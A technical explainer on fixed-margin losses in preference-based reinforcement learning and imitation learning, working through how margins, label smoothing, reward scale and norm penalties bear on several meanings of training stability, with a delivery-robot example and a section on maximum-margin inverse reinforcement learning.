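# Fixed-margin losses in preference-based reinforcement learning and imitation learning: why margins stabilise learning

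## Background: learning from demonstrations and comparisons, and what a margin is

A fixed-margin loss is a training objective that penalises a model until it scores preferred behaviour above other behaviour by a set amount, such as one point. These losses are used in two related fields. In imitation learning, a machine learns a task from demonstrations, and in preference-based reinforcement learning, it learns from judgements about which of two attempts was better. Since 2023, researchers have also used margins when training language models on human preferences. They often credit the margin with stabilising learning, but this claim is hard to assess because "margin" refers to several different formulas and "stable" to at least four different properties.

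### A robot with two routes

A delivery robot at a fork can reach a desk by a corridor four squares long or through a workshop two squares long but full of people. A *reward* is a number that rates a single step. Each corridor square gives a reward of −0.25, each workshop square gives −0.75, and arrival at the desk gives 3. The *return* is the sum of the rewards along a whole trip, or *trajectory*: 3 − 4 × 0.25 = 2 by the corridor and 3 − 2 × 0.75 = 1.5 through the workshop. For long tasks, researchers usually shrink later rewards with a discount factor slightly below one, but these trips are short enough to do without it.

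A *policy* is a rule that maps each situation to an action, or to probabilities of actions. If the robot takes the corridor on 80% of its trips and the workshop on the rest, its expected return is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 1.9. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) defines the *action value* as the expected reward from taking a given action in a given state and then following the policy. At the fork, the corridor has an action value of 2 and the workshop 1.5. The *action gap* is the difference between the values of the best and second-best actions, here 0.5.

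Counting visits also gives 1.9. On an average trip the robot crosses 3.2 corridor squares and 0.4 workshop squares and reaches the desk once, and 3.2 × (−0.25) + 0.4 × (−0.75) + 3 = 1.9. A policy's *visitation distribution*, written ρ, gives the share of time it spends in each state or state-action pair. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also write the value of a policy as visits multiplied by rewards. A learner with the same ρ over states and actions as an expert therefore earns the same return under every possible reward function, including one that nobody has written down.

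### Demonstrations and comparisons

The designer had to choose the robot's rewards. Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017) warn in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* that small changes in rewards can produce very different behaviour. If the penalty for a workshop square had been only 0.25, the workshop trip would have had a return of 2.5 and the best policy would have sent the robot through the crowd. Preference-based reinforcement learning and imitation learning instead try to learn the objective from people's judgements or behaviour.

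A demonstration is a recording of the task done well. For example, a person steers a robot down a corridor while the system logs the states and usually the actions. A comparison is a judgement on two alternatives, which can be two actions in the same state, two states, or two whole trajectories. Wirth and colleagues consider whole trajectories the least demanding for the person, who only has to look at how each attempt turned out, but the algorithm must then work out which of the many steps led to the preference.

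A demonstration can be read as a large set of comparisons in which the demonstrated trajectory ranks above every other trajectory, so the same margin losses can be used in both imitation learning and preference-based reinforcement learning. However, Sikchi, Saran and colleagues (2022), in *A Ranking Game for Imitation Learning*, point out that even unlimited expert data cannot put all trajectories in order, since it doesn't show which of two mediocre attempts is better. Comparisons can show this and are easier to collect, but it takes a great many of them to determine a complicated reward function.

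Either kind of data can be used to learn a reward first and then train a policy on it. Inferring a reward function from demonstrations is called *inverse reinforcement learning*. Many reward functions fit the same behaviour, including one that is zero everywhere. With comparisons, the two steps usually alternate. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), a simulated robot arm attempts a task, and a vision-language model judges pairs or groups of scenes from the attempts. A reward model is fitted to these judgements, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm uses it to improve the arm's policy before the next round of attempts.

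The other option is to train the policy directly. With demonstrations this is *behavioural cloning*, ordinary supervised learning from states to actions. Osa and colleagues advise learning either this mapping or the goal behind it, whichever describes the behaviour more compactly. Goals also transfer better between environments. Arora and Doshi note that a slight change can make a copied policy useless while the reward function still holds.

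For language models, the prompt replaces the state and a complete response replaces the trajectory. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO, 2023) trains on comparisons of responses without a separate reward model. It scores a response as β · log(π/π_ref), where π is the response's probability under the model being trained, π_ref is its probability under a frozen reference model, and β is a constant. A score may therefore be a return, an action value or a scaled log-probability ratio. The losses below require only one such number for each alternative.

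### From a comparison to a loss

Most of this work starts from a model of choice that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write Δ for the score of the preferred behaviour minus the score of the other. The Bradley–Terry model sets the probability of the observed preference at

P = σ(Δ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ)).

For trajectories with returns R₁ and R₂, *Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control* (2025) gives the equivalent form exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)). Dividing top and bottom by exp(R₁) recovers the first formula. With returns of 2 and 1.5, a judge should pick the corridor about 62% of the time. Fitting the model means making the recorded choices as probable as possible, which is equivalent to minimising −log σ(Δ) = log(1 + exp(−Δ)), the *logistic loss*.

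Only differences between scores matter here. Adding ten to every score leaves every probability unchanged, so the data determine the scores only up to a constant, as Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) note in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* The model also cannot represent circular preferences, such as preferring a to b, b to c and c to a. Each behaviour has one score, so the gap between a and c must equal the gap between a and b plus the gap between b and c. Pukdee and colleagues prove that when real judgements break the model, in this way or another, fitting still finds the nearest set of Bradley–Terry probabilities, with more weight on the pairs that people compared more often.

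Under this model, the size of a gap represents how strongly people agree. A gap of 0.5 corresponds to 62% agreement and a gap of 1 to 73%. A designer who requires a gap of 1 for every pair is no longer estimating how strongly people agree.

### Gap, margin and four losses

The *gap*, Δ, is the difference between the model's current scores for the two alternatives in a pair. The *margin*, m, is the gap that the loss requires or sets as a target. The designer sets a *fixed margin* before training and uses it for all pairs. A *loss-scaled margin* is also set in advance, but is larger for alternatives that differ more from the demonstration. An *adaptive margin* varies between pairs according to ratings, a model's estimates or further comparisons.

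Terminology varies between papers. Gaikwad (2025), in *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?*, calls Δ itself the "margin", so that training "increases the margin", while Wirth and colleagues call Δ the utility difference. Their table of losses also includes an *m*, but it multiplies Δ and sets the steepness of a curve. In classification, where the idea began, the margin is the distance between a decision boundary and the data points.

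A designer wants to minimise the number of pairs in the wrong order, but each pair's contribution to that count jumps from one to zero as its gap crosses zero, which gives training no slope to follow. A pair with a gap of only a millionth also counts as correct, which is a reason to require some margin. Training therefore uses a smoother substitute, a *surrogate loss*. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) show in *Generalized Preference Optimization* that three methods for language models differ mainly in which textbook surrogate they apply to the same gap: logistic in DPO, hinge in Sequence Likelihood Calibration (SLiC) and squared in Identity Preference Optimization (IPO). Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO) subtracts a constant from the gap inside the logistic loss. For the robot's two trips, with Δ = 0.5 and m = 1, the losses are as follows.

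| Loss | Formula | Value | Used in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | log(1 + exp(−Δ)) | 0.474 | DPO |
| Hinge | max(0, m − Δ) | 0.5 | SLiC |
| Shifted logistic | log(1 + exp(−(Δ − m))) | 0.974 | SimPO |
| Squared target | (Δ − m)² | 0.25 | IPO |

The losses can't be ranked by the sizes of these numbers, because training follows their slopes. By definition, the losses differ in how they behave around the margin. The hinge loss is zero once the gap reaches m. The squared target loss is zero only at m and rises again beyond it. The shifted logistic loss never reaches zero, so its "margin" shifts the curve without marking a point where training is finished.

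Adding a third trip shows the difference between a floor and a target. Suppose this trip goes through the yard and is worse than the other two. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give gaps of 1, 1 and 2, so every hinge loss is zero at m = 1. The squared target loss is zero only if all three gaps equal 1, which is impossible because the two smaller gaps must add up to the largest. Its lowest possible total is 1/3, with gaps of 2/3, 2/3 and 4/3.

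The meaning of a margin also depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling all the robot's rewards raises the gap between the two routes from 0.5 to 1, which meets the margin but leaves their ranking unchanged. In DPO-style scores, the constant β sets the scale, so a margin of 1 on the scaled gap is a margin of 1/β on the raw difference in log-ratios, or 10 when β is 0.1.

### Where the methods came from

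The hinge loss comes from support vector machines, classifiers from the 1990s that find the boundary with the widest margin. *Mind the Gap* (Mohri and Zhong, 2026) traces its extension to ranking to work published in 2000 and 2002. Inverse reinforcement learning also used margins, from the first algorithms in 2000 to maximum margin planning in 2006. Between 2011 and 2018, researchers also applied margins to ranked trajectories and to the values of single actions. Riad Akrour and colleagues applied the ranking hinge loss to trajectory preferences in 2011, and in 2014 Artem Gritsenko and Dmitry Berenson fitted score differences to differences in rank with a squared loss. In 2022 Sikchi and colleagues trained rewards by regression to a fixed gap, and the language-model objectives in the table followed in 2023 and 2024. Researchers are still changing the formulas. *SLIME* (2026) multiplies a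 hinge by a sigmoid so that the loss vanishes once the gap is wide enough, and *ξ-DPO* (2026) replaces SimPO's shifted logistic loss with the distance between the gap and a target. *AMaPO* (2025) compares SLiC's single constant with a method that takes a separate margin for each pair from an external reward model.

### Four properties called stability

In the most literal sense, training is stable when the optimisation converges instead of diverging or oscillating. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) used the model's own gap on a weaker preference as the margin for a stronger one. This unbounded margin made training unstable: the loss fluctuated rapidly and could explode. They had to clip the margin to a fixed interval and compute it from a slowly updated copy of the model. A loss with no finite minimum can also cause instability.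 *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) describes this for graded judgements such as "slightly better" and "much better", where gradient descent without regularisation can push the thresholds between grades outwards without limit.

A method can converge smoothly in every run yet end with a good policy in one and a poor policy in another, because training depends on random seeds, which set such things as the order of the data. Detecting this variation requires repeated runs. Chittepu and colleagues, for example, compute most of their confidence intervals over six seeds.

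Learning theorists use "stability" to describe how much single data points influence an algorithm. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) restates the definition that an algorithm is *uniformly stable* if removing any one of n training examples changes the expected loss by no more than a bound that shrinks to zero as n grows. Such a bound limits how much worse the algorithm can perform on new data than on its training data. For a risk-adjusted form of IPO's squared loss, *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) derives an expected gap of order 1/n, provided that the policies stay within a bounded class and the fitted preference model is itself stable at that rate.

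However, stable scores do not guarantee a stable order. *Assumption-free stability for ranking problems* (2025) attributes this to the discontinuity of ranking, since a tiny change can reverse the order of two nearly equal scores. A wide gap between scores helps because if removing an example moves no score by more than ε, any pair with a gap above 2ε keeps its order. But the gap offers little protection if the method widened it by scaling up all the scores, because ε may have grown too.

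Finally, learned rewards differ in how reliably they can train a policy. According to Sikchi and colleagues, large rewards can make the optimisation landscape less smooth, while small ones can shrink the action gap until errors in the estimated values change which action looks best. Accuracy on held-out comparisons does not guarantee that a reward will train a policy well. Pukdee and colleagues cite findings that language models learn more effectively from rewards with high variance. They also cite the persistent problem of *reward hacking*, in which a policy earns high scores without doing the task any better. A reward model that ranks every pair correctly, but with tiny differences in reward, would give a policy very little to learn from. Evidence for one of these four properties is not evidence for the others, so the following sections group each claim about margins under the property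 that was proved or measured.

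## How a margin changes the loss during training

Training follows the slope of the loss, so a margin's effect depends on the slope at each gap. On a pair the model already orders correctly, the hinge and squared target losses eventually stop widening the gap, while the plain and shifted logistic losses keep widening it whatever the margin.

### The push on a correctly ordered pair

Here, the *push* on a pair means minus the derivative of its loss with respect to the gap Δ, so a positive push widens the gap and a negative push narrows it. For the logistic loss, the push is σ(−Δ), the probability the model assigns to the wrong choice. It falls from 0.5 at a gap of 0 to 0.12 at 2 and 0.007 at 5. The table compares this push with those from the three losses that contain a margin, for m = 2.

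| Loss | Push | Δ = 0 | Δ = 2 | Δ = 5 | Where the push is zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | σ(−Δ) | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.007 | nowhere |
| Shifted logistic | σ(m − Δ) | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.047 | nowhere |
| Hinge | 1 below m, then 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | at every gap of m or more |
| Squared target | 2(m − Δ) | 4 | 0 | −6 | only at a gap of m |

The hinge loss has a gradient of the same size, with respect to the score difference, for every pair that falls short of the margin, and zero gradient for the others. Late in training, the gradient therefore comes only from pairs that the model has not yet separated by the margin.

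Under the squared target loss, the push grows with the distance from the margin. A badly misordered pair with a gap of −8 has a push of 20, compared with 1 under the hinge loss, so a few such pairs can dominate a training step. When the gap is above the margin, the push changes sign and reduces the gap toward the margin.

Under the shifted logistic loss with a margin of 2, a pair with a gap of 2 gets the same gradient that a pair with a gap of 0 would get without the margin, so the loss keeps widening gaps for longer. The other two losses stop widening a gap once it reaches the margin, but this one does not.

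### Gaps that grow without limit

A loss whose push never reaches zero has no *finite minimiser*, meaning that no finite scores make the loss as low as possible. Disagreement between judges can create one, because opposing labels push the gap in opposite directions. If three of four judges prefer the corridor, the logistic loss is lowest at a gap of log 3, or about 1.1. But if each pair appears only once in the data, it has no opposing label, and a flexible model can keep lowering the loss by widening every gap.

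The gap grows slowly. If training acts directly on one gap Δ, the unshifted logistic loss increases it at the rate σ(−Δ). Starting from zero, the gap satisfies Δ + exp(Δ) = t + 1 at time t. It reaches 5 at t ≈ 152 and 10 at t ≈ 22,000, because Δ is close to log t when t is large. With the shifted logistic loss and m = 2, it reaches 5 at t ≈ 25 and 10 at t ≈ 3,000. At large gaps, the shifted loss increases the gap at a rate of approximately exp(m) × exp(−Δ), so the margin acts like a learning rate exp(m) times as large, or about 7.4 times for m = 2. The gap is then close to log t + m, which still grows without bound.

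Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that the same logarithmic growth occurs in linear classifiers. Their theorem carries over to linear reward functions, where a behaviour's score is a weighted sum of its features. Each comparison contributes a vector x, the features of the preferred behaviour minus those of the other, and the gap is w · x for weights w. The data are *separable* if some weights order every recorded pair correctly. Moving w in the direction of those weights widens every gap. Since every pair has a positive push, this always lowers the loss, so no finite weights can minimise it.

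With small enough steps, gradient descent produces the weights

w(t) = ŵ log t + a remainder,

where the remainder stays bounded for almost every dataset. The vector ŵ is the shortest one that gives every pair a gap of at least 1, which is the solution of a support vector machine that tolerates no errors. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2023) extends the logarithmic growth to constant steps that are too large for the earlier proof.

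Training with the plain logistic loss thus converges in direction to a maximum-margin solution, even though the loss contains no margin. The theorem requires a smooth, decreasing loss whose slope has an exponential tail, and the shifted logistic loss also meets these conditions. Adding the same margin to every pair therefore changes neither the limiting direction of w nor the limiting ranking, since the direction of w determines the order of the scores.

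Real training stops long before this limit. The error in the direction shrinks only as 1/log t, so the two losses can still give different rankings at the end of a run. The result also depends on the optimiser. When Soudry and colleagues trained a small classifier with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, its weights did not converge to the maximum-margin direction.

Scores can grow without the ranking getting worse. Soudry and colleagues also trained an image classifier for 4,000 epochs, or passes through the data. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, the norm of its last-layer weights doubled from 13.6 to 27.5 and its loss on held-out images rose from 0.52 to 1.18, yet its error rate on those images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. As the scores grow, the loss on the few images still misclassified grows too. A rising held-out loss in a reward model could likewise reflect larger scores rather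 than a worse ranking, so accuracy on held-out pairs is worth checking separately.

### One comparison, an infinite gap

Unbounded gaps cause errors when some behaviours appear in very few comparisons. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example with three options whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. The dataset contains 1,000 comparisons between the first and second options and one between the first and third. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the third option wins its comparison with probability 0.27. If it wins, the logistic loss is lowest when the third option scores infinitely higher than the first, and a policy trained on these scores chooses an option whose true reward is 0. If the first option wins instead, the estimated gap between them is still infinite, although the true gap is 1.

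Theoretical guarantees of accurate rewards from unlimited data do not rule this out. For every fixed dataset size above 500, Zhu and colleagues construct a three-option problem in which, with probability at least 0.09, the learned reward's expected loss on new comparisons exceeds the true reward's by an arbitrarily large amount.

A hinge loss would limit the size of this mistake without correcting it. If the scores started equal, training would stop once the third option scored m above the first, so the wrong option would still rank highest. Limiting the gap still helps if a penalty keeps the policy close to a reference policy. Zhu and colleagues show that the best policy under such a penalty gives each option a probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(λr), where r is the learned reward and a larger λ means a weaker penalty. With λ = 1, equal reference probabilities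 and a gap of 2, the better first option would get 12% of the two options' combined probability. With an infinite gap, it would get none, however strong the penalty.

Zhu and colleagues change the labels instead of the loss. After each epoch, their method moves the recorded labels towards the model's current predictions. The model learns the true preference rates for pairs with many comparisons, while rare comparisons have little influence.

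### Label smoothing as an implicit margin

A simpler way to give the logistic loss a finite minimum is *label smoothing*, which treats each recorded preference as correct with probability 1 − ε instead of with certainty. The loss for a pair becomes

−(1 − ε) log σ(Δ) − ε log σ(−Δ).

Its derivative is σ(Δ) − (1 − ε), which is zero at

Δ = log((1 − ε)/ε).

This target is log 9, or about 2.2, for ε = 0.1 and about 4.6 for ε = 0.01. Choosing ε therefore also sets a fixed margin, even if the paper doesn't call it one.

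The smoothed loss also equals log(1 + exp(−Δ)) + εΔ, which is the ordinary logistic loss plus a penalty of ε per unit of gap. The gap stops growing when the gradient of the logistic term has shrunk to ε in size. Beyond this point, the smoothed loss pulls the gap back, but much more weakly than the squared target loss does. At a gap of 5 with ε = 0.1, the pull is 0.09, compared with 5.6 for a squared loss with the same target. The pull never exceeds ε, so an unusually wide gap cannot dominate a training step.

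In *Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning via Aligned Experience Estimation*, Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2024) use label smoothing in SEER, a method for learning control tasks from preferences. They reason that a hard label requires a predicted probability of exactly 1, which only an infinite difference in return can produce. A reward model trained towards this target overfits, especially when the set of possible actions is very large. SEER therefore trains the reward model on smoothed labels, with 0.5 for ties. It also estimates action values using only actions stored from past experience, and uses a penalty to keep the policy close to the actions that have high values under these conservative estimates.

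In these experiments, a tanh function already kept the reward for each step between −1 and 1, but the loss depends on the difference in total reward between two segments of behaviour. For segments of 50 steps, that difference could reach 100, far beyond the point where the logistic loss flattens out. Smoothing with ε = 0.1 would set a target difference of 2.2, or an average of 0.044 per step. This restricts the total difference far more tightly than the tanh does, although the rewards for individual steps can still differ widely and cancel out in the sum.

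Bai and colleagues ran SEER 15 times on each of several offline tasks with real human preferences. On four maze tasks, its normalised score averaged 58.7, compared with 49.4 for the Preference Transformer, which uses a more elaborate reward model, and 58.8 for an algorithm given the true reward. On four robot-arm tasks, its success rate averaged 77.0%, slightly below the 79.3% of a method that learns no separate reward model. SEER did not consistently reduce the variation between runs. On one maze, its standard deviation was 15.0 and the Preference Transformer's was 3.8, though their mean scores were similar (69.0 and 70.1). On one locomotion task, SEER had both the smaller standard deviation (4.3, compared with 33.9) and the higher mean score (96.8, compared with 69.0).

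These comparisons test smoothing together with the penalty on the policy, but Bai and colleagues also ran a separate experiment that varied only the amount of smoothing. Some smoothing improved returns, too much reduced them, and harder tasks needed less than easier ones. This supports the idea that a finite target helps performance, but the experiment did not test convergence or consistency between runs. For language models, *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) recommends label smoothing to reduce overfitting on strongly preferred pairs. Disagreement limits the gap, and these pairs have the least of it.

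### How the scale of the reward reaches the policy

The size of the learned rewards matters because many reinforcement learning algorithms weigh reward against something else. One common choice is the policy's *entropy*, a measure of how random its actions are. The algorithm maximises reward + α × entropy, where α is the *temperature*. If every reward is multiplied by c, the objective becomes

c × reward + α × entropy = c × (reward + (α/c) × entropy).

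The factor outside the brackets does not change which policy is best, so multiplying the reward by c has the same effect as dividing a fixed temperature α by c. At the delivery robot's fork, the best policy chooses each route with a probability proportional to exp(value/α). If the corridor has a value of 2, the workshop has a value of 1.5 and α = 0.5, the robot takes the corridor 73% of the time. If the rewards are four times as large, it takes the corridor 98% of the time and almost stops exploring the workshop.

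*Soft Actor-Critic* (2018), which introduced a widely used algorithm of this kind, reports that reward scale was the only setting that needed tuning and that the best value differed between tasks. *Policy Optimization Reinforcement Learning with Entropy Regularization* (2019) concludes that the ratio of temperature to reward scale determines how much a policy explores. Training a reward model for longer with an unbounded loss changes this ratio. If the model's scores doubled, as the weights of the image classifier did, the effective temperature would halve.

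Newer implementations reduce this problem. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how modern versions of Soft Actor-Critic adjust the temperature automatically, raising it when the policy's entropy is below a target value and lowering it when the entropy is above. If all rewards double once, the temperature can double too and restore the old behaviour, but it has to keep adjusting if the rewards keep changing between rounds of reward learning. The case for using a margin to control reward scale is therefore strongest when the temperature, or the penalty for leaving a reference policy, is fixed.

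Errors in the reward also accumulate over time. Suppose that the learned reward is wrong by at most δ at every step and that the discount factor is γ. The value of a policy can then be wrong by at most

δ + γδ + γ²δ + … = δ/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.05 per step can become an error of 5 in the value. Two actions can have errors in opposite directions, so only an action gap above 10 guarantees the right choice between them. A margin helps only if it widens the action gap by a larger factor than it increases the errors. Rescaling the reward cannot do this because it multiplies both by the same factor.

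### Learned rewards that drift

Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, describe a drift that no margin on the gap can prevent. Their method learns action values directly and recovers the reward from them using the *Bellman equation*, which defines an action's value as its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. Adding a constant to every reward leaves the Bradley–Terry model's preference probabilities unchanged but shifts the action values. With γ = 0.99, adding 1 to each reward adds 100 to each value in a task that never ends. The algorithm repeatedly improves its policy, which raises the values, and the preference loss does nothing to limit this rise. Hejna and Sadigh warn that training on this loss alone gives poor results and may never converge. They add a penalty on the squared size of the recovered rewards, which selects one solution and keeps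 the rewards near zero.

The logistic, hinge and squared target losses all depend only on the difference between two scores. Replacing the logistic loss with either of the others would therefore let a margin set how far apart the scores are, but not how high they are. Controlling their level requires a loss that depends on the individual scores.

Some imitation learning methods do this by giving each score its own target. *RIZE* (2025) describes earlier methods that use squared penalties to pull the expert's rewards towards +1 and the learner's towards −1. These targets set a gap of 2 and centre the rewards on zero. *LS-IQ* (2023) introduced one of these methods, Least Squares Inverse Q-Learning. It shows that the method's measure of the difference between expert and learner is bounded, that this bounds the reward and the action values, and that learning becomes markedly more stable. *RIZE*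 argues that fixed targets are too rigid and replaces them with targets that change with the policy. It proves that the rewards converge to a weighted average of the expert's and learner's targets, so the rewards stay bounded without a fixed margin.

Drift can also start from a reward function that a person wrote. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill use preferences to learn a correction to a flawed reward. In one test, an agent should water every tomato plant on a small grid. The preferences compare the agent's attempts with those of a reference policy that waters only some of the plants but usually does better early in training. Under the standard logistic loss, the correction for the reference policy's moves grew without bound. The agent learned to overvalue those moves and stopped looking for the other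 plants.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added two squared penalties to the loss. The first discourages any correction on pairs that the original reward already ranks correctly. The second applies to pairs that it ranks wrongly, and discourages changes to the preferred attempt's reward, so that the correction mostly lowers the reward of the worse attempt. Without these penalties, performance was lower in all four test environments, with three random seeds in each, and fluctuated substantially more as the agent collected more preferences.

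Some of these swings have causes other than the size of the reward. In the same tomato grid, a reward model trained from scratch learned to reward every entry into a plant's square, although only the first visit should count, and the agent ended up staying at one plant. Another method in the comparison bounded its correction with a tanh but still failed, because its agent kept returning to one part of the grid and gathered no comparisons elsewhere. Bounding the reward or adding a margin would not supply the missing comparisons.

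### When a margin is more than a unit

Doubling the delivery robot's rewards was enough to meet a margin of 1. Similarly, any model that orders every pair correctly can meet any margin by scaling up its scores. If nothing penalises large scores, raising the margin from 1 to 10 changes the scale of the scores needed, but not which rankings can reach zero hinge loss. It can still affect a particular run, because the scores start near zero and must grow more to meet the larger margin.

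A penalty on the size of the weights removes this freedom. With a penalty of λ‖w‖² added to a hinge loss, where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector, the best gap for a single pair whose features differ by 1 is the smaller of m and 1/(2λ). For λ = 0.1, a margin of 1 produces a gap of 1, but a margin of 10 produces a gap of only 5, because beyond 5 the penalty grows faster than the hinge loss falls.

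The margin and the penalty are not independent settings. Substituting w = m × v turns the objective into m times the sum of a hinge loss with a margin of 1 and a penalty of λm‖v‖². A margin of m with penalty λ therefore gives the same ranking as a margin of 1 with penalty λm, but with scores m times as large. Doubling the margin while keeping λ fixed doubles the effective strength of the penalty.

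Bounded outputs also fix the scale of the rewards. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) states that reward models in preference-based reinforcement learning typically end in a tanh. If the reward for a step lies between −1 and 1, the rewards for two single steps can differ by at most 2. A hinge loss with a margin of 3 could then never reach zero, and it would keep pushing the preferred step's reward towards 1 and the other's towards −1. For longer segments, the maximum difference grows with the number of steps, so the same margin becomes easier to meet.

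A reference policy fixes how much reward corresponds to a given departure from the reference, so a margin has a definite size. The reference policy alone doesn't cap the reward gap between preferred and rejected responses, because the probability of a rejected response can approach zero, which sends its logarithm to minus infinity.

The Bellman equation fixes the scale of action values only if the environment supplies the rewards. An agent that receives a reward of 3 for reaching the desk cannot multiply all its values by ten and still satisfy the equation. If the rewards are also learned, they can grow along with the values, which is why Hejna and Sadigh needed a separate penalty.

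### What the stability theorem guarantees

For one of the four meanings of stability, the influence of single training examples, a theorem covers hinge losses directly. Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, studied algorithms that minimise the average loss over n examples plus the penalty λ‖w‖². Applied to comparisons with a linear reward, their result is that removing one comparison changes the gap of any pair by at most

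κ²/(2λn),

where κ is the greatest possible length of a pair's feature difference.

The proof first bounds how far the weights can move when one comparison is removed. The removed term has weight 1/n in the average and a slope of at most 1 with respect to the gap. Because the penalty curves the objective upward in every direction, the weights that minimise it move by at most κ/(2λn). The proof then bounds the change in a gap. A gap is the product of the weights and a feature difference of length at most κ, so it changes by at most κ²/(2λn).

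With 1,000 comparisons, κ = 2 and λ = 0.1, no gap can change by more than 0.02, so every pair with a wider gap keeps its order. If λ is 0.001 instead, the limit rises to 2, so a pair that just meets a margin of 1 could reverse its order.

This bound does not depend on the margin m. The hinge loss has a slope of at most 1 for every m, and so does the ordinary logistic loss, so the same guarantee holds for the logistic loss without a margin. The guarantee comes from the norm penalty. Without the penalty, a hinge loss on separable data has infinitely many solutions with zero loss, and removing one comparison can change which of them training reaches. Bousquet and Elisseeff note that algorithms that only minimise their training error are not stable in this sense.

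The margin does matter when the theorem is used to predict errors on new data. Bousquet and Elisseeff divide the possible change in the score by the margin, so a larger m makes the algorithm more stable relative to the margin. This is the same trade-off as before, because raising m at a fixed λ strengthens the effective penalty. A larger m also leaves more training pairs short of the margin, which raises the predicted error.

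The resulting bound on the error rate is loose. With a margin of 1, κ = 2 and λ = 0.1, its largest term at 95% confidence is about 81 × √(1.5/n). For n = 1,000 comparisons, this term is about 3, so the bound is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Reducing the term to 0.1 would take almost a million comparisons.

Both results apply to linear models and to kernel methods, which are linear in a transformed set of features. The proof relies on a bowl-shaped objective with a single minimum, which deep reward networks lack. The error bound also assumes that the comparisons are drawn independently from one source. This fails when reward learning and policy training alternate, because the preferences collected in one round shape the policy that generates the next round's pairs.

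## Maximum-margin inverse reinforcement learning

Demonstrations show only the preferred behaviour, so an inverse reinforcement learning algorithm has to find its own alternatives to compare with the expert. It also has to choose among many rewards that fit the expert equally well. The earliest algorithms looked for the reward under which the expert beats the alternatives by the largest margin.

### Why a reward of zero fits every expert

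Ng and Russell (2000) worked out which rewards make an observed policy optimal in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose an expert always steers the delivery robot down the corridor. If each corridor square has reward c, each workshop square h and the desk d, the corridor route has return 4c + d and the workshop route 2h + d. The corridor is optimal whenever 4c ≥ 2h. The original rewards of c = −0.25 and h = −0.75 satisfy this inequality, but so do c = −0.001 and h = −0.003, or zero for both.

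The general condition has the same form. Let r be the vector of rewards for all states, P* the matrix of transition probabilities under the expert's actions, and P_a the matrix under some other action a. The values of the states under the expert's policy satisfy v = r + γP*v, so v = (I − γP*)⁻¹r. The expert is optimal exactly when its action leads, on average, to states at least as valuable as those that any other action leads to:

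(P* − P_a)(I − γP*)⁻¹ r ≥ 0 for every other action a.

This gives one linear inequality per state and alternative action, and r = 0 satisfies them all. In a task that never ends, every constant reward does too, as Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025) point out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*. Requiring the expert's policy to be the only optimal one would exclude r = 0, but Skanda Vaidyanath's review *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that it would still allow rewards arbitrarily close to zero, because dividing a valid reward by any positive number leaves it valid.

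### Ng and Russell's linear programme

Ng and Russell therefore chose the reward by maximising

Σ_s min_a [(P*(s) − P_a(s))(I − γP*)⁻¹ r] − λ‖r‖₁,

subject to the inequalities above and to |r(s)| ≤ r_max in every state. Here P(s) is the row of the matrix for state s, and the minimum over a picks out the next-best action. Multiplied by γ, each term in the sum is the action gap in that state. The bound r_max stops the programme from widening the gaps simply by scaling up the reward. The penalty ‖r‖₁, the sum of the absolute rewards, favours rewards that are zero in most states.

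For the robot, if r_max = 1 and we count only the choice at the fork, the objective is 4c − 2h − λ(4|c| + 2|h| + |d|). If λ is below 1, the best solution is c = 1, h = −1 and d = 0, with a gap of 6. If λ is above 1, the best solution is zero everywhere. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker derive a general formula for this threshold. Ng and Russell recommended setting λ just below the threshold, to get the simplest reward that is not zero everywhere.

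The reward found for the robot also shows that a wide gap guarantees little. It rewards corridor squares and gives nothing for reaching the desk, so a robot that could turn round would do best by pacing the corridor forever. The programme would exclude this reward only if its inequalities included the action of turning round.

The objective adds up the gaps, so it doesn't require a gap of any particular size in each state. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker ran the programme on a 16 × 16 grid with the expert's full policy. The recovered reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true one (1 would mean the same direction), and its optimal policy chose the expert's action in 94% of states. The inequalities make the expert's action optimal everywhere, so the mismatches in the other 6% must come from ties, where the gap is zero, or from rounding errors.

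Ng and Russell ran three small tests. In the first, an agent crosses a 5 × 5 grid from one corner to the opposite one, and 30% of its moves go in a random direction. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) reproduces their plots, in which the fitted reward becomes simpler as λ rises. The second test was the mountain-car task, in which a car must reach the top of a hill. Its reward was a weighted sum of 26 bell-shaped functions of the car's position. The third was a continuous version of the grid. Shaz-5 reimplemented all three in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*. The fitted reward came close to the true one on the small grid and captured its structure for the car, and the solutions on the continuous grid were reasonable. These tests show that a margin can pick out a sensible reward, but they don't compare it with other ways of choosing one. *Offline Inverse RL* (2024) presents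 algorithms that avoid this choice by estimating the whole set of compatible rewards.

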